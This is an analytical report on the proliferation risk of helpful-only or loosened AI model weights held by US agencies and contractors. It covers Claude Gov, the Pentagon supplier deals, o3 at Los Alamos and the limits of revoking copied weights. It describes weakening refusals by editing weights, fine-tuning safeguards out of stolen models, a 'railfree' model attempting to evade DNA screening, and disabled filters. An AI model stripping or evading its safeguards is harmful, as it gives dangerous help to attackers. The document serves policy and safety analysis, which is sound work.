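# The proliferation risk of helpful-only AI model weights held by governments and contractors

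## What helpful-only weights are and why their spread is a worry

A helpful-only model is a large language model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Like any language model, it consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored as ordinary files. Anyone with the files can copy them and, with suitable hardware, run the model.

Soldiers and intelligence analysts ask about weapons, violence and terrorist tactics as part of their jobs, and commercial models often decline to answer. Some governments therefore want models that refuse less, and some want the weights on their own networks. Proliferation becomes a worry when a government gets both, because it or its contractor then holds the weights of a model that rarely or never refuses, and a copy could reach a criminal group or a hostile state.

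### How refusals get into the weights

A developer first trains a model to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, meaning the techniques that developers apply after initial training.

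Refusals come from post-training too. The developer collects requests that the model should refuse, then either trains it to imitate suitable replies or has it write its own replies and rewards the better ones. Each round changes the weights slightly. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of French or organic chemistry, so an administrator cannot remove it by deleting a separate file.

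Models' replies have become subtler than a flat "no". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges the safety of the answer itself and rates a hard refusal as worthless to the user. The model learns to offer cautions, safer alternatives and whatever information stays within the limits. An ordinary model is one that companies sell to the public after training it either to refuse outright or to respond in this way. Such a model may therefore withhold something without saying so.

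Refusals can severely limit a model's usefulness to military users. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked 31 public models 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them, the highest share, and GPT 5 Nano answered 1.5%. The veterans had chosen questions that a model might well treat as unsafe, so the results overstate how often models would refuse a soldier's everyday questions.

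The researchers, who work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the military, then edited the weights of one of the company's own models to weaken its refusals. Its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, though it still refused 29.0%. The edited model is a loosened variant, meaning any model whose weights someone has changed so that it refuses less, and a helpful-only model is the extreme case.

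### A model with its filters off

Developers seldom rely on trained refusals alone. OpenAI protects against cyber abuse with refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of offenders. Only the refusals are in the weights. The classifiers are separate programs that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Together with monitoring and account checks, they form a safeguard stack around the model. A developer can switch off parts of this stack for a particular customer without changing the model.

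A model with its content filters disabled is still some way from helpful-only. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two versions of the model after OpenAI disabled its biological content filters. One was representative of the version OpenAI meant to launch, and the other was "railfree", another name for helpful-only. One task was to get past the screening that commercial DNA suppliers carry out. The launch candidate refused outright, with or without the filters. The railfree version attempted the task and set a record score, though SecureBio thought its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice.

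A developer can also turn off its filters by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its human feedback platforms without its bioweapon classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The lapse was serious, but such a flag does not change the model's weights.

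Developers' own wording does not always make clear whether a model is helpful-only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users and relaxes some of those filters. In one passage Anthropic writes that Mythos "has no safeguards", yet in Anthropic's tests Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic reserves the term "helpful-only" for a different version, which it made during training.

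Vetted users of Mythos receive a permission grant, which gives them wider permissions through account settings, system instructions or exemptions from filters but leaves the weights unchanged. Developers can prepare a model for such grants in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company's models should behave, contains some fixed rules and a larger body of defaults, many of which users or the businesses building on the model can override. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct example. The company trained Astra so that it can make the model's refusal boundary stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A developer could presumably train a model whose boundary can be made more permissive, and whoever controlled that setting would then control what the model refuses.

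### Why developers make helpful-only models

Helpful-only models exist before any government asks for one, because developers need them for their own tests. If a model declines a question about virology, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic found that refusals could lower scores on several of its biology tests, including exercises in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, so it took some results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. OpenAI does the same for dual-use areas of biology in which it has trained its models to refuse.

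A helpful-only model has no consistent advantage over an ordinary one on work that the ordinary model will do. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another, about which animals' cells certain bat viruses can enter, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. The main difference is that the helpful-only model will usually do tasks that the ordinary model declines. The term "helpful-only" describes how a developer trained the model and doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Anthropic saw its helpful-only snapshot occasionally refuse, or underperform, on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

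Helpful-only versions become more dangerous as the underlying models become more capable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an influence campaign on its own, and the fully trained model kept refusing. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed to have become too easy.

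People outside the developer also work with these versions. SecureBio tested a helpful-only checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of Astra as well as the earlier one. The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, acknowledges that developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean ordinary models with their filters off or helpful-only ones. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and its agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement also does not specify whether CAISI receives the model files or only queries the models remotely, which matters more for proliferation.

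### What changes, and who holds the files

Changing either a model's weights or its permissions can make it refuse less. Who has custody, meaning physical and administrative control of a copy of the weights, is a separate choice. The custodian may be the developer, a cloud provider, an agency or a contractor. An agency with hosted access uses the model through a service while the developer keeps control of the weights, so the agency can use a very permissive model without having a copy of the weights to lose. Another agency may hold the complete weights of a model that refuses as much as the public version does.

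| | Developer or its cloud provider has custody | Agency or contractor has custody |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions change** | Vetted life scientists use Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic, with some filters relaxed | An agency runs an unaltered open-weight model on its own servers, with no filters around it |
| **Weights change** | OpenAI tests a helpful-only version of Astra | EdgeRunner AI holds the model that FitzGerald and colleagues edited to refuse less |

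The agency in the table is hypothetical. EdgeRunner built its model on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. EdgeRunner could therefore edit its own copy without anyone's permission.

News reports often give too little detail to place a deal in the table. In May 2026, The Standard's *Microsoft xAI and Google will share AI models with US govt* mentioned that the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks. Deployment on a classified network does not establish whether a model is ordinary or loosened, or whether the department, a cloud company or the developer controls access to the machines.

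### The argument in five steps

The case for treating helpful-only weights as a proliferation risk runs as follows.

1. Someone puts the loosening into the weights.
2. Copies of those weights go to governments and their contractors.
3. A copy can escape, through theft, a leak or carelessness.
4. An escaped loosened copy does more harm than an escaped copy of the ordinary model would.
5. A permission grant would have met the same need without leaving such a file.

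EdgeRunner has shown that a model's restrictions can be loosened in the weights themselves, and a weights file can in principle be stolen. Official secrecy makes it hard to establish how many loosened copies governments hold and how well they guard them. People who agree on everything else may still differ a good deal over how likely a copy is to escape. The comparison of harm and the claim about permissions are open to deeper dispute.

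Developers themselves consider unprotected models dangerous. Anthropic judged in 2026 that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Anthropic's listed protections are live filters, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bug bounty with threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing), and security against the theft of weights. All but the last depend on Anthropic running the model itself. Someone who stole an ordinary model's weights would face only its trained refusals, which a helpful-only model lacks.

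But the refusals may not be much of an obstacle. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, notes that attackers could fine-tune the safety measures out of a stolen model to make their own helpful-only version. If they can do this cheaply and without damaging the model, stealing helpful-only weights saves them very little, and the main worry is any powerful weights leaving the developer's hands, helpful-only or not. How much the distinction matters therefore depends on how much labour and skill the thief is spared, which will differ between an intelligence service and a small criminal group. Banerjee also doubts that stolen frontier weights would sell for much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

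On permissions, the military refusal tests give the sceptics some support. FitzGerald and colleagues assumed that filters had caused the blank replies, and counted these separately because filters are much easier to change or remove than a model's core behaviour. On the veterans' questions, Claude 4.5 Opus returned a blank 2.1% of the time and refused 45.1% of the time, so switching off the filters would have recovered only a small part of the missing answers. The researchers conclude that military models need deeper specialised training to reach zero refusals.

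Besides removing filters, a developer can train a model to relax its refusals when the system instructions identify an authorised user, as OpenAI's overridable defaults already do for milder matters. A test of ordinary commercial models, none of which had been prepared for soldiers, cannot show whether this training would relax refusals enough for work that is violent by nature. If it would, the agency has little reason to want helpful-only weights. Otherwise, those weights may be the only way to get a capability the agency really needs, and most of the argument is then about how to guard them.

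## Which loosened models governments have received, and who holds the files

Most public information about AI models in government hands comes from company announcements, leaked contract terms and officials' remarks to reporters. It covers what an agency may do with a model much better than where the weights are and who could copy them. Readers can also easily mistake looser contract terms or a relaxed filter for a change to the weights.

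The best-documented cases are American, and most of them involve the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon has asked for

The AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, requires officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Under such a clause, a supplier gives up its own list of forbidden uses and accepts any use the law allows. The clause doesn't change the model's weights, so an officer may still get a refusal when asking a question about explosives that the contract permits.

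Another passage of the strategy, quoted by Defense One, bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Tuning usually means training, so a supplier might have to retrain a model to comply. But the passage is about diversity policy and what the department calls social ideology, so it probably isn't an order for models that never refuse.

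The department had pressed for looser terms before the memorandum. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also pushed companies to offer their tools on classified networks without their usual restrictions on users, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic would not drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

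During that dispute, in February 2026, defense officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The dispute was over permitted uses, but the threat also matters for weights, because a government that could compel a developer to supply a model on its terms might also try to compel it to train one that refuses less, or to hand over the files. The threat did not settle whether the Act legally extends that far.

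So the Pentagon has plainly demanded wider permissions. It has not publicly demanded helpful-only weights.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the clearest public example of a leading developer making models that refuse less for a government. Anthropic announced it in June 2025 as a custom set of models for US national security customers, and said agencies "at the highest level" were already using them. It listed several improvements, including that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may assume that a document marked secret has been leaked and decline to summarise it, even for an analyst whose job is to read such documents.

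Anthropic did not explain how it reduced Claude Gov's refusals. It advertised better command of languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better understanding of intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Account settings can't improve a model's command of a dialect, so Anthropic probably gave Claude Gov further training. The looser handling of classified material probably came from the same training, which would make Claude Gov a loosened variant. But Anthropic could also have trained the models for languages and reduced the refusals through system instructions.

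Even on the first reading, Claude Gov is some way from helpful-only. Anthropic claimed fewer refusals for one kind of material and did not mention other requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. It also said the models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but did not publish their scores.

Anthropic had separately loosened its contract terms for some agencies. A reader's comment on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy on exceptions. The policy let carefully selected government bodies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Such an exception changes what an agency is permitted to do and could apply to any Claude model, custom or not.

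It is harder to establish who holds the files. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that Claude was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems until February 2026. It worked there as part of Maven, a toolkit from the defence contractor Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). But a contractor can build a model into its software while the weights stay on a cloud company's servers, so Palantir's role does not show that it held the files. It is also unclear whether Maven used Claude Gov or an ordinary Claude.

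The Pentagon has since moved most of this work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90% had moved and that he expected to finish that month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael was talking about which models people use, and he did not say what had happened to any copies of Claude's weights on classified machines.

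The National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's ban, according to reports that Breaking Defense cited in May. The public had no access to Mythos at the time. The agency may have used the model through Anthropic's servers or held its own copy, and the risk of theft differs greatly between the two.

### The OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements

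OpenAI has made the most explicit public commitment about the kind of model it supplies. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026), the company wrote that it was not providing the department with "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models". The second phrase would rule out a helpful-only model. The deployment is cloud-only, OpenAI runs the safeguard stack and can update the classifiers, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI also ruled out deployment on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone.

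The only contract wording OpenAI published is about permitted uses. Its commitments on hosting and the type of model appear in its own description of the deal, and it did not name the cloud provider. A cloud-only deployment should keep the weights off the department's own machines, but they still have to be on servers that a classified network can reach, and whoever runs those servers has physical custody of them.

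In the same post, OpenAI alleged that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. If true, loosened deployments are more common than the announcements suggest. But OpenAI named no lab and gave no evidence, and it was arguing that its own deal was better than its rivals'.

The agreement was also narrower than its title suggests, since OpenAI added on March 2 that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. By September ChatGPT was running on Maven, according to Vincent, and OpenAI had joined a further round of agreements, so the February description may no longer cover everything the military has.

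Google's agreement, signed in late April 2026, gives the government more say over safeguards. Reuters, citing a report in The Information, wrote that Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage".

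The deal poses less proliferation risk than it might seem to, because relaxing filters gives the Pentagon a more permissive service without creating a new weights file. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was providing API access (a way for software to send requests to a model and receive its replies) to its "commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". This suggests that the Pentagon is using ordinary weights held by Google. However, "including" means the models may also run elsewhere, and "safety settings" in a second-hand account of a contract could cover more than filters. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) also described many details as unclear. Still, there is no public evidence that Google retrained a model to refuse less for the Pentagon.

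Less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A defense official confirmed to Axios in February that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. According to *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026), the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard as a contract term. Neither the company nor the department has described any change to Grok's refusals or filters, or disclosed who runs the servers. Grok has been deployed in some form, since Michael told reporters in September that users on Maven found it much faster than its rivals.

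On May 1 the Pentagon covered these suppliers in a single announcement. The first list had seven companies, and Oracle was added within hours. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names all eight and approves them for Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. It does not mention model refusals or who holds the weights. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had not yet settled their contracts.

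Members of Congress have had little more information. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether OpenAI's terms still matched those of February. Her other questions were about surveillance, autonomous weapons, testing and how the department chose its suppliers. She did not ask where the weights were or who guarded them, although the contracts might include that information.

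### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's general AI platform, which Breaking Defense describes as secure but unclassified. It opened in December 2025 to a workforce of about three million. Its first model was Google's Gemini (Kampmark, 2026, *Perilous Surrender*), and by September 2026 it also offered ChatGPT and Grok.

Vincent calls the newer models "government-tuned", and the article's summary calls them "military-tuned", but neither phrase is explained. Tuning could mean further training, which would change the weights. But journalists also use the word loosely, and here it might refer to system instructions or to the security arrangements that any government supplier must make. The phrases alone are therefore not enough evidence to call these models loosened.

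GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users by May, according to the Department of War. Any of them might misuse a model or leak what it tells them, but they can all share one hosted copy of the weights, and users who have only a chat window cannot copy the files behind it. An official complained to Vincent that the platform offered no API access and no way to build agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself), even though the department had boasted in May of hundreds of thousands of agents.

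### The weights at Los Alamos

The clearest case of a developer placing a leading closed model's weights at a government site comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works for the Department of Energy.

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, from January 2025, that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons, would share the machine. Los Alamos planned from the start to move it to a classified network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI also promised that researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise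 on safety.

The weights for OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's most capable models, arrived in May 2025 for installation on Venado. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI sent them in locked metal briefcases with armed security. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited the laboratory in January 2026, so he did not see the delivery, and he names no source for the briefcases. The laboratory's own announcement does not mention the briefcases. But the story is plausible, because the laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet and somebody had to bring the files in.

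Accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to a classified network. In a release of August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3, while Vox dates the move to August. Before the move, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. Afterwards, the laboratory reserved the machine for national security work, including studies of how plutonium ages. Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

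Unlike with hosted access, the weights are on a machine at the laboratory. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, so a government site and a contractor are both involved in custody. Because the network is closed, OpenAI can't watch the conversations from its own servers, and any filters around the model have to run inside the laboratory. In their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory do not say whether the stored weights are encrypted, how many people can reach them, or whether OpenAI could erase them.

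They don't mention refusals either. An ordinary o3 would presumably decline some questions about nuclear weapons, which gives the laboratory a reason to want a looser version. Los Alamos National Laboratory writes elsewhere that mainstream models are unsuitable for sensitive scientific data but "specially adapted versions" can handle it. The adaptation might be training that reduces refusals, but it might equally be training on technical documents or just installation on an isolated machine. The Los Alamos case is good evidence that a developer will let its weights leave its premises, but it doesn't show whether the model was loosened.

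The case also shows that a company's policy towards one department does not determine how it supplies others. OpenAI made its cloud-only commitment to the Pentagon nine months after the briefcase delivery, and at that point it was serving some national security customers from the cloud and others from a supercomputer in New Mexico. The weapons laboratories also use both methods. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the lab set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud for sensitive but unclassified questions.

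A thief would gain less from stealing o3 today than in 2025, since OpenAI has released several stronger models. But Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. If OpenAI or another developer installs its current models on them, the laboratory will hold models much more valuable to a thief than o3.

### Government evaluators

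Government testers such as CAISI also receive models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI's promise about "non-safety trained models" concerned the Pentagon, so it does not apply to CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

CAISI could do most of this work without holding any files. Testers send a model questions and score its answers, which they can do as well with a hosted helpful-only model as with a local one. The same is true of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government. Examining the numbers inside a model requires deeper access, but a developer can provide some of that access on its own servers too.

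An evaluator can't send a question about a secret weapon design to an ordinary commercial server, so in classified tests the model has to run on a classified system. That system could belong to a cleared cloud provider or to the government. NIST has not said which kind CAISI uses, or whether any of the models it tests there are helpful-only.

### Whether any military customer has helpful-only weights

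There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a military customer holds fully helpful-only weights. Claude Gov probably has looser weights, but nobody has disclosed who stores them. If an agency had a copy on its own servers, the government would hold a loosened model, but not a helpful-only one by Anthropic's description. Los Alamos has the weights of o3, with no disclosed loosening. EdgeRunner AI, a military contractor, holds loosened weights, but its edited model still refuses some requests.

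The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Agencies do not have to announce what they run on classified networks, and they can loosen open-weight models themselves, which leaves no contract for a journalist to uncover. Michael told CNBC in May that the department had signed up open-source providers, which he called "a new effort".

| Case | What became looser | Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Main unknowns |
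|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Refusals on classified material, probably through the weights | Classified environments | Undisclosed | Training method; fate of any copies after the Pentagon's move to other suppliers |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Contract terms; OpenAI keeps its safeguard stack | Cloud only, as of February 2026 | OpenAI or an unnamed cloud provider | Which cloud; whether later agreements changed the terms |
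| Google and the Pentagon | Contract terms, and filters on request | Google infrastructure, possibly elsewhere too | Apparently Google | Which filters have changed; any other locations |
| xAI and the Pentagon | Contract terms | Classified systems, including Maven | Undisclosed | Any change to filters or weights |
| GenAI.mil | Nothing confirmed | Unclassified military platform | Undisclosed | What "government-tuned" means |
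| o3 at Los Alamos | Nothing confirmed | Venado, on a closed classified network | The laboratory, which a contractor manages | Any change to refusals; OpenAI's remaining control |
| CAISI evaluations | Safeguards reduced or removed | Undisclosed; some tests may be on classified systems | Undisclosed | Whether the models are helpful-only; whether access is hosted |

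## Why a permission can be withdrawn and a copied weight file cannot

A developer that has given an agency a more permissive model may later want to withdraw it, because the agency might have misused the model or new tests might have shown that it is more dangerous than expected. The developer can cut off access immediately if it still runs the model itself, but if the agency has its own copy of the weights, the developer can only ask the agency to stop using them.

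### Withdrawing a permission

With hosted access, the agency sends every request to a machine the developer controls. Each request includes a credential, usually a long secret key, which the developer's software uses to look up the agency's account. The account record lists the agency's permissions, such as which filters to skip and which system instructions to add before the model reads the question.

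To withdraw a permission, an administrator edits the agency's permission record without changing the weights. When the agency's next request arrives, the software reads the new record and applies the earlier limits again. The developer can also revoke the agency's key, and the next request then gets an error message.

The developer can also cut off a thief. Someone who steals an agency's key can use the permissive model until someone notices, but only by sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cancel the key without knowing who the thief is.

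Withdrawing permission doesn't undo past use, however. The agency keeps the answers it has already received, and with enough of them it could train another model to imitate the first, a method known as distillation.

Events in early 2026 show how quickly access to a model can be withdrawn. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what the agencies did. Almost at once, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration told agencies that its shared AI service would suspend all Anthropic models. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. By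 the end of that week the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models on its systems.

In these cases the customers ended their own access, but the job was still mostly to change a setting or block a connection. The court did not describe how each agency reached Claude, though most civilian offices presumably used it as an online service.

### Withdrawing a file

If the weights are on servers belonging to the agency or its contractor, taking the model back involves three steps.

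1. Find every copy. Each machine running the model has one, and there will probably be others in backups, on test systems, with subcontractors and on the drives used for delivery.
2. Delete each copy or put a different model in its place.
3. Check that nobody missed one.

The developer can't delete the copies itself, because it doesn't know where they are and can't log in to the machines, which may be on a classified network. Even an inspector whom the agency lets in could confirm that a file is gone from a particular disk but couldn't rule out copies on other disks, so the developer has to rely on the agency's assurance that every copy has been deleted.

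Judge Lin, who decided Anthropic's case in California on August 27, 2026, described how little control the company had over the Claude models on Pentagon systems. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends once it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. The deployed model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company cannot send out a small correction, as a software firm would, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The department and its cloud providers then test the replacement on prompts that imitate real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision, before they approve it for use.

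If Anthropic wanted Claude Gov to refuse more requests, it would have to train a stricter version and persuade the Pentagon to install it, but the Pentagon could keep using the old one.

Anthropic might not learn that it had a reason to act. Claude Gov lacks the public version's live filters and has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything or affect how the model behaves. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts.

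The usage policy for Pentagon work was therefore, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still barred the two uses in dispute. If Anthropic had withdrawn permission for one of the allowed uses, the agency would have breached the contract by continuing, but the model would still have answered the same questions.

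These findings also partly clarify who held Claude Gov. Anthropic did not have custody in any useful sense, even if the files were in a cloud company's data centre. A model stored in the cloud can be out of its developer's reach if the customer or a contractor controls that part of the cloud.

The evidence for Anthropic's lack of control comes from sworn statements by two of its executives. The company had an interest in appearing powerless, because the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much control. But the government had an equally strong interest in proving the executives wrong, and it produced no evidence against them despite having access to the machines. On March 17 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared that its leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He filed another declaration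 a week later that omitted this claim. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile given the same account to a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington.

If someone steals a copy of the weights, the agency may not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The agency also can't find a copy on somebody else's computer. Even if investigators identify the thief, a criminal gang or foreign intelligence service has no reason to delete the file and may already have passed it on. Deleting every copy the agency holds doesn't affect the stolen one.

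Model weights are static, so a stolen copy doesn't expire. Unless hardware locks tie it to approved machines, it will run as well in five years as on the day of the theft, though better models will probably have made it less valuable by then.

### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

Recalling a model can be slow even when nobody has stolen it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a useful test because the Pentagon wanted the model gone and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

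In early March 2026 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The ban also applied to defence contractors. On September 10, more than a week after the deadline, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the work had moved.

The lawsuits may have affected the timetable. The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation but left the department free to change suppliers. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other. Its judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

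Officials must have spent most of the six months choosing other models, testing them and rebuilding the tools that relied on Claude, since deleting files takes far less time. Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier, so part of the move was much quicker. An agency could presumably switch a model off in a day if it was prepared to do without one.

The Pentagon wasn't prepared to stop using Anthropic's services immediately. Trump's order gave it six months to phase them out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing them during that time. An agency that keeps a model on its own servers is likely to depend on it, and will want a replacement before giving it up. A developer that asks for its weights back can probably expect a similar delay, and a longer one if the agency doesn't agree that it should stop using the model.

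Contractors complicated the removal because some of the products they sell to the government use Claude or were built with its help. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about Anthropic-assisted work in those products. Many of the products send requests to a model and do not contain its weights, so the main problem was finding which ones depended on Claude. Anyone looking for stray copies of a weights file would have to question the same long chain of suppliers.

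Michael's figure counts work that has moved, but a team that switches to ChatGPT can still leave Claude's weights in a backup for years. The chief information officer's instruction to remove products from all systems might cover backups, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that the department or its contractors deleted the weights, or that anyone checked.

In April, according to news reports in the court record, NASA, like the National Security Agency, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. An official trying to list every Claude model in government hands that month would have had to keep revising the list.

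### The case for a model that its maker cannot switch off

A military commander has good reason to want a model that nobody can take back. Michael made this argument in a four-page memorandum of March 2, which was the Pentagon's entire official rationale for calling Anthropic a risk. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

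The danger Michael described is real for a hosted model, although he was wrong about the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. A developer that runs the servers could tighten a filter or revoke a key during a war, whether out of conviction, under pressure from its staff or because of a court order. It could also go bankrupt or suffer a cyberattack. An agency with its own copy of the weights avoids these risks because nobody outside the agency can reach the model.

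Thayer (2026) makes a broader version of the complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, and thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His objection applies to contract terms as well as to servers, because an officer who isn't sure whether the supplier will object may hesitate even if the supplier can't interfere.

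The armed forces worried about dependence on suppliers long before they bought language models. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces the worry to aircraft such as the C-17 and the F-22, for which the services lacked some of the technical data rights they needed, leaving them less freedom over maintenance. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on acquiring intellectual property in AI systems. The Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade a system with or without the company that made it.

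A right to modify a language model is of little use without the weights, so the policy of independence leads towards the agency holding them. An agency that has both the right and the weights can later train the refusals away by itself, even if the developer delivered an ordinary model.

The government has less drastic ways to guard against a shut-off. Trope points out that standard procurement rules require a contractor to keep working while a dispute with the government is unresolved. A company that stopped would probably breach its contract and would hurt its chances of winning others. But a commander who needs the model immediately cannot wait for a legal remedy.

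The Pentagon can also buy from several companies. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He was mostly concerned that a supplier might fall behind its rivals, but using several hosted models also makes the military less vulnerable to any one company withdrawing access. Contracts and second suppliers don't help a unit that has lost its connection. That unit needs a local copy, so the argument for custody of the weights is strong for this kind of work.

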